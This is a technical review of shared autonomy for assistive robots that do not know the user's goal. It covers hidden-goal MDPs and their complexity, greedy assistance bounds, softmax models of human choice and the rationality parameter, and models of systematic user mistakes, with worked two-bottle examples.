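# Shared autonomy when the robot does not know the person's goal

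## The decision problem of helping someone whose goal is unknown

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot's own decision-making together determine how the person's goal is pursued. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of the field, uses "shared control" for the same thing. In many such systems, nobody tells the robot the goal. The robot must choose how to help based only on what the person has done so far, often before those actions make the goal clear.

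Help from the robot is useful to people with a wheelchair-mounted arm because they usually steer it with a joystick that has two or three axes, while the arm may have seven degrees of freedom. The standard workaround is mode switching, in which the user presses a button to change between moving the gripper through space and turning it. In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 11 people without disabilities used mode switching to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. Trials took 111.9 seconds on average, with 11.1 mode switches and 52.7 pauses. A better choice of joystick axes cut the average time to 76.8 seconds without any guess about the goal, so part of the difficulty comes from the interface. But an arm that recognised the banana as the target could also turn the gripper by itself.

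In teleoperation, the person steers the robot, while in teaming, the person and robot act separately on the same task. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) studied both. In the teleoperation task, the user controlled a robot arm holding a fork and wanted one of several bites on a plate. In the teaming task, a person wrapped boxes at a shared workbench while a robot had to stamp a different box. To stay out of the way, the robot had to predict which box the person would take next. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bütepage and Kragic, 2017) reserves "collaboration" for partners who adapt to each other's intentions as they work, and uses "cooperation" when each works on a separate subtask.

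### Asking for the goal

Javdani and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on the person to state the goal. Many goals, such as where to set an object down or how large a bite to cut, lie on a continuum, and a spoken command cannot specify them precisely. Earlier studies also suggest that collaboration suffers when people must keep announcing their intentions. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) give a third reason, "language mismatch", which means that what a person says may not correspond to anything in the computer's model.

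Language models have since weakened that last reason. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that is given a loose preference ("something healthy"), watches what the person fetches, and asks a question only when its uncertainty outweighs a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is high just after a question and falls with time. Over 967 simulated meals, the robot identified the right dish at 57.5 percent of time steps without questions, and at 75 to 79 percent with them, depending on the language model. It asked about two questions per meal. However, the simulated cooks made no mistakes, and the physical robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step. That may be fast enough for a kitchen where partners take turns, but Javdani and colleagues' joystick system updates its help 50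 times a second.

Telling the robot the goal does not guarantee good help either. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot arm that guessed the user's goal with a system that users told what they wanted. On tasks that both systems were prepared for, the guessing arm succeeded more often and took less time. Of the 12 users, 8 liked the system that was told the goal least of the four methods they tried, and some complained that it resisted their inputs. The two systems also generated their movements differently, so the study does not isolate the effect of being told the goal, but it does show that a robot that knows the goal must still work out how to act on it.

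One compromise is for the robot to guess the goal and the person to confirm it. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that watches a few frames of teleoperation and proposes a "mission" in words. If the operator approves, the robot completes it. The model has to infer more than the movement shows, since an operator who grasps an apple may want to put it on a plate, put it in a basket or hand it to another person. The robot therefore still needs a way to reason about goals it has not been told, even when the person can confirm its guess.

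### From a known goal to a hidden one

When the robot knows the goal, the standard model of its choices is a Markov decision process (MDP). A state x describes the situation at one moment, including the position of the arm, the orientation of the gripper and the positions of the objects. At each step the person takes an action u, such as a push on the joystick, and the robot takes an action a. The next state is x′ with probability T(x′ | x, u, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones. Each step has a cost C_g(x, u, a), which may count time, effort or distance from the goal g. Some papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

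A cheap step can lead somewhere bad, so the robot also needs the cost-to-go, the total cost still expected from a state until the person reaches the goal. Write V_g(x) for the lowest cost-to-go that any robot policy can achieve from x when the person wants g. The robot can then score each action as

Q_g(x, u, a) = C_g(x, u, a) + E[V_g(x′)],

the cost now plus the expected cost-to-go from wherever the action leads. The best action has the smallest score. To compute it the robot must predict what the person will do next, which takes a model of the person's own policy, π(u | x, g). A common choice is the softmax model, in which an action becomes exponentially less likely the costlier it is for the goal.

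When the robot does not know the person's goal, it does not know which of the scores Q_g to minimise. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models decisions in which part of the state is hidden, as the goal is here. The robot receives observations that depend on the hidden part and keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over what that part might be. Its policy now maps beliefs to actions. An action can help by changing the state of the world or by providing information, and much of the difficulty of POMDPs comes from weighing these two benefits against each other.

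A hidden-goal MDP is the special case in which the robot sees everything except the goal. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 as an "assistant POMDP" in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. They contrasted it with COACH, a system that prompts people with dementia through daily activities. In COACH, the goal is fixed and the state of the world is uncertain, whereas their assistant sees the world and has to infer the goal. In 2010, Fern and Tadepalli named the hidden-goal MDP and published the first complexity results for it.

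The definition includes a set of states, a finite set of goals, separate sets of actions for the person and the assistant, a transition rule, a reward function, the person's policy, and starting distributions over states and goals. The assistant must maximize the person's expected reward. Each goal can be pictured as defining an ordinary MDP over the same states. One of these MDPs is drawn at random at the start, and the assistant isn't told which. The person's actions are the evidence about which one was drawn, so the assistant's policy has to depend on the history as well as the current state. For example, the right help for an arm in a given position may depend on the route by which the person brought it there.

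Fern and colleagues first tested their assistant in a grid of rooms where a player walks to wood, food or gold and must open a door at every step. The assistant, a "doorman", does not know which item the player is after and may open one door before each move. With 12 students playing, it saved more than half of the actions that an optimal player would have needed alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the longer journal article on the same work, reports that, by comparison, opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent.

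### How hard the problem is

Fern and Tadepalli proved that, in the worst case, choosing how to help is as hard when only the goal is hidden as when other parts of the state may be hidden too. They showed that deciding whether some assistant policy reaches a given expected reward within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete for hidden-goal MDPs, even if every action has only one possible outcome. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known algorithm solves all their cases in polynomial time.

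The proof, given in full in the 2014 article, uses a logical formula whose variables the person and the assistant set in turn. The world is deterministic, so the randomness comes from the person, who sets half of the variables by tossing a coin. The assistant sets the other half. The hidden goal is one clause of the formula, chosen at random, and the assistant receives a reward of 1 if that clause is true. It can average 1 only if it can make every clause true however the coins fall, and deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

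As Fern and colleagues point out, this person is unusual. Their actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information, whereas someone steering towards a bottle reveals much more. The theorem therefore rules out a fast method that is optimal for every hidden-goal MDP, but it doesn't rule out simple methods that do well on realistic ones.

Fern and Tadepalli studied a restricted version of the problem, the helper-action MDP. For each action the person might take, the assistant has a matching helper action, like opening the door the person is about to use. If the person then takes that action, the assistant earns a bonus of 1. This version assumes that the person is competent alone, accepts any help that suits the goal, and loses nothing when the help is wrong. Choosing optimally is still PSPACE-complete if the world can behave randomly, but a greedy policy,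 which never looks ahead, has a performance guarantee.

At each step, the greedy policy considers the goals that the person's actions have not ruled out and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability. If the person declines an offer that suited at least half of the remaining probability, all the goals it suited are ruled out. If the offer suited less than half, the action the person preferred also suits less than half, because the policy chose the offer with the largest share, and only the goals that fit the preferred action remain. Each wrong offer therefore removes at least half of the remaining probability, so at most 2⁻ⁿ is left after n wrong offers. The true goal g is never ruled out, so its prior probability P(g) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, which means n is at most −log₂ P(g).

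Averaged over goals, this limit is the entropy of the prior, which measures how spread out the prior is and is never more than log₂ of the number of goals. With eight equally likely goals, the greedy assistant makes at most three wrong offers, however long the task. The number of wrong offers is also its regret, the reward it loses compared with an assistant that knows the goal. Fern and Tadepalli also constructed cases in which every policy has an expected regret of at least half of log₂ of the number of goals.

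The guarantee does not carry over to hidden-goal MDPs in general, and neither paper gives an analogous result for them. It should not be expected to carry over, because some wrong actions have to be undone. Opening a door that nobody uses does no harm, but a robot arm that has moved towards the wrong object must move back. Fern and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in their second test, a kitchen game in which the player had to put wrongly fetched ingredients back on the shelf. The assistant often waited, and the players still had to perform about 60 percent of the actions themselves.

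### What a designer must settle

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) observes that methods which infer a goal and then plan for it usually take as given the set of possible goals, the link between actions and goals, and the person's policy. Some recent work relaxes these assumptions. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) still treats the true goal as the hidden state of a POMDP, but does not require the designer to know the dynamics or list the goals beforehand.

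In the hidden-goal MDP, the goal is by definition fixed until the episode ends. Javdani and colleagues also assume a fixed goal, though they let the person change how to reach it, for instance where to grasp an object. Real users can change goals midway, as players did in informal trials before the doorman and kitchen studies. The experimenters therefore assigned the goals in those studies, so the good results are little evidence of how well the assistance works for people who change their minds. Fu and colleagues let the goal change. For example, once the user has opened the oven, "put food in the oven" can join the list of candidates.

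Javdani and colleagues assume that the user acts as if steering alone, and the 2006 paper likewise has a person "oblivious" to the assistant. This simplifies inference because each action is then evidence only about the goal. The doorman players did not all fit this assumption. Some kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, but others were more flexible. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a subtler dependence on the robot, in which users keep steering after it has inferred their goal because they cannot see that it has. A person may even change goals because of what the robot does, which a model with a fixed goal cannot represent.

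The last choice is whose actions are carried out. In the hidden-goal MDP, the person and the assistant take turns. In *Casper* (2025), a system for assisted teleoperation, the robot executes either the person's command or its own at any moment. Fu and colleagues execute a weighted mixture of the two. The robot's share is zero until one goal passes a probability of 0.8 and a tenth after that, so the user can always overrule it. Javdani and colleagues apply both actions together, and the robot chooses its action after seeing the person's. In an earlier version, only the robot's action moved the arm, and the robot was penalised for departing from the joystick input. After linearisation, the two versions give the same command. The choice matters more when the robot's share is large, because the arm's path then reflects the robot's guess as well as what the person wants.

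### A person who does not yet know

In all these models, the person knows the goal from the start and only the robot is uncertain about it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person knows. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In this version, the person learns what each machine is worth by playing it, while the robot sees which machines the person plays but not the payouts.

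Someone who has never tasted either of two drinks doesn't yet know which they prefer. Their early choice may be an experiment, and a robot that reads it as a preference will draw the wrong conclusion. Chan and colleagues found that the person who does best alone is not always the one who does best with help, because the robot learns more from choices that reveal the payouts. In the hidden-goal problem, by contrast, the person already knows which drink they want but has not said.

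### Two bottles

A small case of the hidden-goal problem is enough to compare methods. A robot arm stands before a table with one bottle to its left and one to its right. The person has chosen one of the bottles and does not change their mind. The robot knows that the person wants one of the two, but not which one. The arm can move left, forward or right. For each bottle, a move's extra cost is how much more it costs in total to reach that bottle by making that move next instead of the best one available.

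| Bottle the person wants | Left | Forward | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bottle | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Right bottle | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Moving straight to the wanted bottle adds no penalty, while moving to the other one adds a penalty of 2 because the arm has to come back. Moving forward is never the best move for either bottle, but it is always close to the best. Javdani and colleagues draw the same contrast using the position of a hand. When the hand is directly between two objects, no movement helps with both, but when it is further back, moving forward brings it closer to each. They choose movements that help with both objects by hindsight optimization, which scores an action as if the robot were about to learn the goal.

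## Modelling a person who acts well but not perfectly

To treat a push on the joystick as evidence, the robot needs to know how likely that push would be for each goal the person might have. If it assumes that people always take the best action, it rules out the left bottle after a single accidental push towards the right one, and no later push can reverse that. If it assumes that people act at random, their pushes carry no information about the goal. The softmax model lies between these two assumptions, making good actions more likely than bad ones but giving every action some chance of occurring.

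### From costs to probabilities

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the model to a choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom each option o has a positive desirability v(o), and a person picks it with probability

P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o′),

where the sum runs over all the options. The ratio between the probabilities of two options then depends only on those two, whatever else is available.

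The axiom leaves open how desirability depends on cost. Suppose that only differences in cost matter, so that adding the same amount to every option changes nothing. The ratio v(o)/v(o′) must then depend only on the difference between the two costs, and the only continuous functions with this property are exponentials. For a person in state x with goal g, this gives

P(u | x, g) = exp(−β Q_g(x, u)) / Σ exp(−β Q_g(x, u′)).

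Q_g(x, u) is the cost of the person's action u plus the cost-to-go after it, and β ≥ 0 is the rationality parameter. If Q_g is 1 higher for one action than for another, the person is exp(β) times less likely to take it.

The other justification assumes that the robot knows only the average cost c that people incur. Many distributions over actions have that average, and the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out, adds the fewest further assumptions. This distribution maximises −Σ p(u) log p(u) subject to Σ p(u) = 1 and Σ p(u) Q(u) = c. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to each p(u) to zero gives log p(u) = −β Q(u) + constant, which is the softmax model again. Here β is the Lagrange multiplier on the average-cost constraint, and it grows as c approaches the lowest possible cost.

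Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy argument to whole sequences of actions in 2008. Javdani and colleagues recount that Ziebart later showed that minimising the worst-case prediction loss leads to the same exponential form. On this reading, the model is a cautious prediction for an observer who knows little about the people being observed, and it need not describe how they decide. Luce's axiom, by contrast, is a claim about human choices, so experiments can contradict it.

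### The two bottles

For a person who wants the left bottle, the extra costs of moving left, forward and right are 0, 0.5 and 2. We can use these instead of the full costs because the two differ only by a constant, which cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights. At β = 1 the three weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. They add up to 1.74, and dividing each by this sum gives the middle row below.

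| β | Left | Forward | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.002 |

For a person who wants the right bottle, the left and right columns swap. A push to the left is therefore exp(2β) times as likely from someone who wants the left bottle as from someone who wants the right one. This ratio is about 7 at β = 1 and about 400 at β = 3, so one push at β = 3 is as much evidence as three at β = 1. A push forward is equally likely for both goals at any β, so it does not help to tell them apart.

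### Why β means nothing without the costs

β and the costs enter the model only as a product. A designer who switches from seconds to milliseconds makes every cost 1,000 times larger, and must divide β by 1,000 to keep the same probabilities. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) has the same result in an economic setting. When β is unknown, the method estimates the person's cost parameters already multiplied by β.

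We can therefore tell little about how rational a person is from a value such as β = 10. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* uses β = 10 with a cost of 0.7 times the error in a push's direction, in radians, plus 0.3 times the relative error in its strength. A push of the right strength but 30 degrees off course is about a fortieth as likely as a perfect one. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) also tries β = 10, for people walking across a room, but its cost is the length of the route. With lengths in metres, a step that adds 10 centimetres is more than a third as likely as a direct one.

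Javdani and colleagues specify the cost by hand and do not include a β. The cost is constant while the gripper is far from a target, then falls linearly to zero as the gripper approaches. They chose this shape because they saw users move fast at first and slow down to align the gripper. Raising the constant sharpens the robot's predictions just as raising β would.

The cost also determines what counts as a mistake. *Legible Shared Autonomy* rewards progress towards the goal and penalizes effort, so a gentle push is not necessarily a mistake. In *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026), the cost is the distance travelled so far plus the distance still to go. Fu and colleagues instead compare the direction of the joystick input, averaged over one second, with the direction the robot would move for each goal. This comparison would treat a different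 but equally good route as a mistake, and lowering β would only hide the problem by making all inputs count for less.

### Sequences of actions

The formula needs a cost-to-go, which depends on what the person does later. One option is to assume that they err now and act perfectly afterwards. Ziebart's version assumes that they go on erring in the same way. It gives a whole sequence ξ the probability P(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−β C_g(ξ)), where C_g(ξ) is the total cost of the sequence. Listing every sequence is hopeless, since three actions over ten steps already allow 59,049 of them. But total cost is a sum over steps, so a computer can work backwards from the last step with

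Q̃_g(x, u) = C_g(x, u) + E[Ṽ_g(x′)],

Ṽ_g(x) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β Q̃_g(x, u)).

The probability of an action is then exp(β(Ṽ_g(x) − Q̃_g(x, u))). This procedure, soft value iteration, is ordinary value iteration with a soft minimum in place of the minimum. The soft minimum of 0, 0.5 and 2 is −0.55 at β = 1 and −0.07 at β = 3, and it approaches the true minimum of 0 as β grows. The soft minimum is below the true minimum because every alternative adds to the sum. A state with several good ways forward therefore has a lower soft cost than a state with only one, even if the best way forward is equally good in both.

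*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance when actions have random outcomes. It therefore applies the softmax to each action in turn, given the state the person has reached. In continuous spaces, exact soft value iteration takes too much computation for real-time use. Javdani and colleagues borrow an approximation around the best trajectory that replaces the soft costs with ordinary minimum costs. With their simple cost, these have a closed formula, so the system can keep up with the joystick.

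### Choosing β by hand

According to Ghosal and colleagues, much of the earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or picked one value by rule of thumb. This requires no data, but setting β too high can do more harm than setting it too low. If the person's choice costs Δ more than their best option, its probability under the true goal is at most exp(−βΔ), so the robot's support for the true goal can shrink exponentially as β rises. When someone who wants the left bottle slips to the right, the robot's odds favour the wrong bottle by about 7 to 1 at β = 1 and 400 to 1 at β = 3. If β is too low and the person makes no mistakes, the true goal still fits their actions at least as well as any other, and the robot is only less sure of it.

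Ghosal and colleagues saw this asymmetry in simulated grid worlds, where overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to expert, and trained its method on each one's demonstrations with β set to each of the four values. It also found that slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it.

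In both studies, robots learn what people want from a fixed set of examples, where slow learning does little harm. In shared autonomy, a low β means the person has to push more times before the robot can tell the goals apart. These experiments do not measure that extra effort.

### Fitting β to data

If the designer knows what people were trying to do, the most likely β is the value at which the average cost predicted by the model equals the average cost people actually incurred. In the bottle example, the model predicts an average extra cost per move of 0.83 at β = 0, 0.33 at β = 1 and 0.10 at β = 3. If people who want the left bottle incur an average extra cost of 0.33 per move, the best fit is β = 1.

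*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* got its value of 10 from such a fit to 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. On 194 further movements, the inference module identified the target 75 percent of the time after a quarter of the path, 91 percent after half and 99 percent after three quarters. The fit also set the weights in the cost, and the module smoothed and recalibrated its probabilities, so these figures do not show how much β contributed.

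Ghosal and colleagues collected calibration data by giving people a known objective and asking them to act on it. Seven users moved through a grid world with deliberately slippery controls, and also compared pairs of routes. When the robot learned from the slippery demonstrations, its estimates were better with a fitted β than with the default of 1. Fitting β made little difference for the comparisons, which users answered almost perfectly.

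The same person can therefore need a different β for a joystick than for a menu, so changing the interface can mean recalibrating. Calibration also relies on people pursuing an assigned objective as they would their own, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to arrange outside the laboratory. In their simulations, fitting a single β helped with the systematic errors of short-sighted people but not with those of over-optimistic people.

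### Estimating β during the task

A fixed β cannot adjust when a person starts to behave in a way the model does not explain. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues proposed treating β as "model confidence" and estimating it while the robot works. Their robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every human action. Between updates, it evens them out slightly so that old evidence counts for less.

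Suppose there are two bottles, and the person pushes left and then right, with the second move having the same costs as the first. The pair of pushes fits both goals equally badly. If β was equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3 at the start, the probability of 3 drops from a third to 1 percent, and the probability of 0 rises to 71 percent. From then on, the robot treats each push as weaker evidence of the person's goal.

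Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same room. They compared their adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the adaptive robot stayed farther from them than either fixed version and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the robot's list, the distances were similar but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recordings, the people could not react to the robot.

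Online estimation can take little computation. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses only two values of β, 1 and a lower value that the designer chooses according to how much unexpected movement the robot should guard against. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, replaced the scale of β values with a set of candidate policies that differ in how far ahead the person reasons about the robot. Their robot also gives less weight to old observations, but they tested it only in simulation.

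A low β indicates that the model is failing but doesn't identify the cause. A tremor, an unseen obstacle and an unlisted goal can all produce the same estimate. A quadcopter that only has to avoid someone can sensibly keep its distance in all three cases, but a robot that is supposed to help has no such safe default. If it holds back when β is low, it may give the least help to people with unsteady hands, who may need the most.

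### More than one β

Recent work has begun to split β into separate parameters. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one value for how well a person chooses a plan and another for how well they carry it out. Someone who picks the right grasp but steers shakily would have a high value for the first and a low value for the second, whereas a single β would combine the two.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature of the task its own β. For example, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table, keeping the cup upright but passing the laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy with the cup. The weight on distance to the laptop is near zero in the first case, and the β for that feature is near zero in the second. Behaviour depends only on the product of the weight and β, so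 demonstrations alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names them to the person and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 users and a real robot arm, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale normalised to the range of possible rewards. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and showing the robot's own attempt first made it worse by 0.016. The experimenters ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study tests whether naming the feature helps, not whether the robot can identify it.

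β can also vary from one judgement to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, study language models trained on human comparisons, and lower β for each comparison that a second language model rates as probably biased. The trained models chose biased answers less often. The people in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) are still finding out what they like, so their estimates of the rewards improve with time. An early bad choice can then come from a wrong estimate, which a fixed β would misread as noise.

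These methods make the model more flexible but give the designer more to set or estimate. Merker and colleagues still tune a "high" and a "low" β on simulated people. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that most current Bayesian methods for learning rewards require the designer to supply β, and leaves inferring it from demonstrations to future work.

### Near-duplicate options

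Whatever the value of β, the softmax model gives too much probability to a group of options that are nearly the same. If there are two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add two more routes on the right that are just as good and barely differ from the first, each of the four gets 0.25. The probability of going left has halved, although the left route has not changed. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this problem in 1960, soon after Luce's work. It matters for robots because the possible movements of an arm form a continuum, so any list of them contains many that are nearly alike.

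Duplicates can also make a neutral action count as evidence. Suppose the designer of the bottle robot lists three almost identical moves to the right and only one to the left. At β = 1, a push forward now has probability 0.30 if the person wants the left bottle and 0.16 if they want the right one, so it favours the left bottle by nearly 2 to 1. In soft value iteration, duplicates also affect earlier steps. Listing every action in a state three times lowers that state's soft cost by (log 3)/β, which is 1.1 at β = 1, so the model predicts that people will head for states with longer action lists.

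Bobu and colleagues' repair, which they call LESS, divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−β C(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

The similarity s is largest for trajectories with the same features, such as the same distance from an obstacle, and decreases as their features differ more. If the three moves to the right have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to everything else, each one's weight shrinks to a third, so together they count as one move. A push forward is then neutral again.

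To test whether people choose this way, Bobu and colleagues showed online participants a grid with routes around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5 percent chose the left. Another group of 37 people saw three similar routes on the right, and 41 percent chose the left. For this second group, the softmax model predicted 23 percent and LESS predicted 47.5 percent. The softmax prediction was clearly too low, but the sample is too small to show whether the extra routes drew a few people away from the left or none.

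The benefit for a robot's inferences is less clear. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, then checked how much the robot's conclusions depended on which alternative trajectories it sampled. When the task was to keep away from a laptop and the robot learned from one demonstration, LESS gave steadier conclusions than the softmax model with up to 100 sampled alternatives. With 300 or more, the difference disappeared, and when the robot pooled all 12 demonstrations, the softmax model was steadier. The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences. LESS also needs a measure of similarity, so a designer must decide which differences between movements matter to the person.

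## Modelling systematic mistakes and limited reasoning

In the softmax model, the chance of a bad push for a given goal and state does not depend on earlier pushes, so good pushes should outweigh bad ones over a long task. This fails when a person makes the same mistake every time. Someone who thinks the joystick is reversed will keep pushing the wrong way, and the robot will count each push as more evidence for the wrong goal.

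Suppose a person wants the left-hand bottle but believes that pushing right moves the arm left. Suppose also that the extra costs stay the same from one move to the next. At β = 1, three pushes to the right favour the right-hand bottle by about 400 to 1. Lowering β to 0.1 only delays the error, since 30 pushes then have the same effect. Estimating β during the task does not expose the error, because the person looks like a very reliable user who wants the right-hand bottle. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two bottles and for β values of 0, 1 and 3, three pushes raise the probability of the right-hand bottle to 95 percent and that of β = 3 from a third to 67 percent.

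*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) slightly extends the standard model by letting β vary with the state. A person can then be reliable in open space and unreliable near the edge of the table. But as long as β is not negative, the best action is still the most likely one in every state, so the model cannot represent someone who regularly prefers a worse one.

### False beliefs about the machine

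A person may make a wrong push that would be right if the arm moved the way they think it does. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models this. The person still follows the softmax rule, but computes the cost-to-go with the transition rule they believe, T̂, instead of the real rule T.

To estimate T̂, an algorithm uses recordings of people performing tasks with known goals and searches for the T̂ that makes their actions most likely. The robot cannot learn T̂ by watching where the arm goes, because the arm's motion follows T. If the only task is to reach the left bottle, a T̂ in which every push leads straight to that bottle explains any action the person takes. Adding tasks with other goals rules out such solutions.

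Once the robot has T̂, it can correct a command without working out the person's goal. It predicts the next state the person expects the command to produce, then takes the action whose real outcome is closest to that state. When the person in our example pushes right, expecting the arm to go left, the arm goes left. This method needs no list of possible goals, but it helps only with the next step.

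Reddy and colleagues tested the correction with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without help, the players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The fitted T̂ ran slower than the real game. With the correction, players landed successfully significantly more often, and their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. But the correction cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent. A slower game is probably easier for anyone, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from matching the players' beliefs.

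Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The fitted T̂ would then describe how they plan, not what they believe. The method assumes that T̂ stays fixed, which suits a user who has had some practice but still finds the controls unintuitive. If the user is still learning, the robot would keep correcting mistakes they no longer make.

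### Unintended inputs

A person can understand the arm perfectly and still send it the wrong command because a hand slips or two buttons are close together. A designer can separate these slips from poor choices by assuming that the person first picks an intended action u′ and that the interface then registers an action u:

P(u | x, g) = Σ m(u | x, u′) P(u′ | x, g),

where the sum runs over the intended actions and m is the probability that u′ comes out as u.

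Suppose that β = 3 and that one in ten sideways pushes registers as its opposite. A push to the right favours the right bottle by about 9 to 1, compared with 400 to 1 when the interface makes no errors. However rational the person is, a single push can never favour either bottle by more than 9 to 1. The softmax model alone would give the same ratio at β = 1.1, but it would predict forward pushes 34 percent of the time, instead of the actual 18 percent.

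Reddy and colleagues include a version of this idea, a model that estimates how likely the user was to have intended each possible action, given the action received. They tested it on simulated users moving around a seven-by-seven grid with their four direction buttons scrambled. The model made the users' beliefs easier to learn when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it differed from square to square. Their Lunar Lander study modelled users' mistaken beliefs about the game's physics, so it did not test this approach on real slips of the hand.

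### Consistent habits

Some regular mistakes involve neither a false belief nor a slip. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who walks to work by route A for four days, although route B is shorter. If the observer knows that the person just wants to get to the office, the softmax model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because earlier choices do not affect its predictions. Their alternative applies the softmax to whole policies:

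P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following the policy π. In this model, the person draws one policy at the start and keeps to it. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but each action is now evidence about the policy and therefore about later actions. After four walks along route A, the model predicts a fifth.

A policy sets action probabilities for every state, so there are far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a state and a random vector as inputs, where each vector represents one policy. The training favours policies that earn high rewards and differ from each other. They then generate thousands of runs from these policies and train a second network to predict the next action from the run so far. The method needs no data from people, but the designer must know the reward.

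Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the softmax model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other players, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person.

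Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot cooks and paired them with a simulated human player. The cooks trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the softmax model. Giving them a memory of the player's earlier moves made little difference, so the gain may have come more from practising with varied partners than from adapting to the current one. They suggest that cooks with a memory may simply be harder to train.

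### Limited reasoning about the robot

In the models so far, the person reasons about the arm but not about the robot's choices. People who expect help may act differently, but they rarely think through every consequence of the robot's actions. The level-k model from game theory describes this limited reasoning. Each player assumes that the other reasons one level lower. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues apply the model to a person and a robot that act on the same system at once and share a cost function, which includes the distance from the target state and the effort of both.

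One method is to build a bank of candidate policies before the task. The first human policy is the best way to do the task with no help, and the first robot policy is the best response to it. The second human policy is the best response to that robot policy, and so on, until the bank holds five human and five robot policies. Under certain conditions, the sequence approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. The equilibrium represents a fully rational person, and the five human policies represent people who stop reasoning earlier.

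During the task, the robot scores each human policy by how well it predicts the system's motion. After every short interval, the robot simulates that interval once for each candidate j, starting from the measured state and using its own known input. The prediction error ρ_j is the gap between the simulated and actual paths, added up over the interval. The robot keeps a running total,

R_j ← λ R_j + ρ_j,

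and gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(−βR_j). Here β sets how strongly prediction errors count, and does not measure the person's rationality. The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values discount old errors faster.

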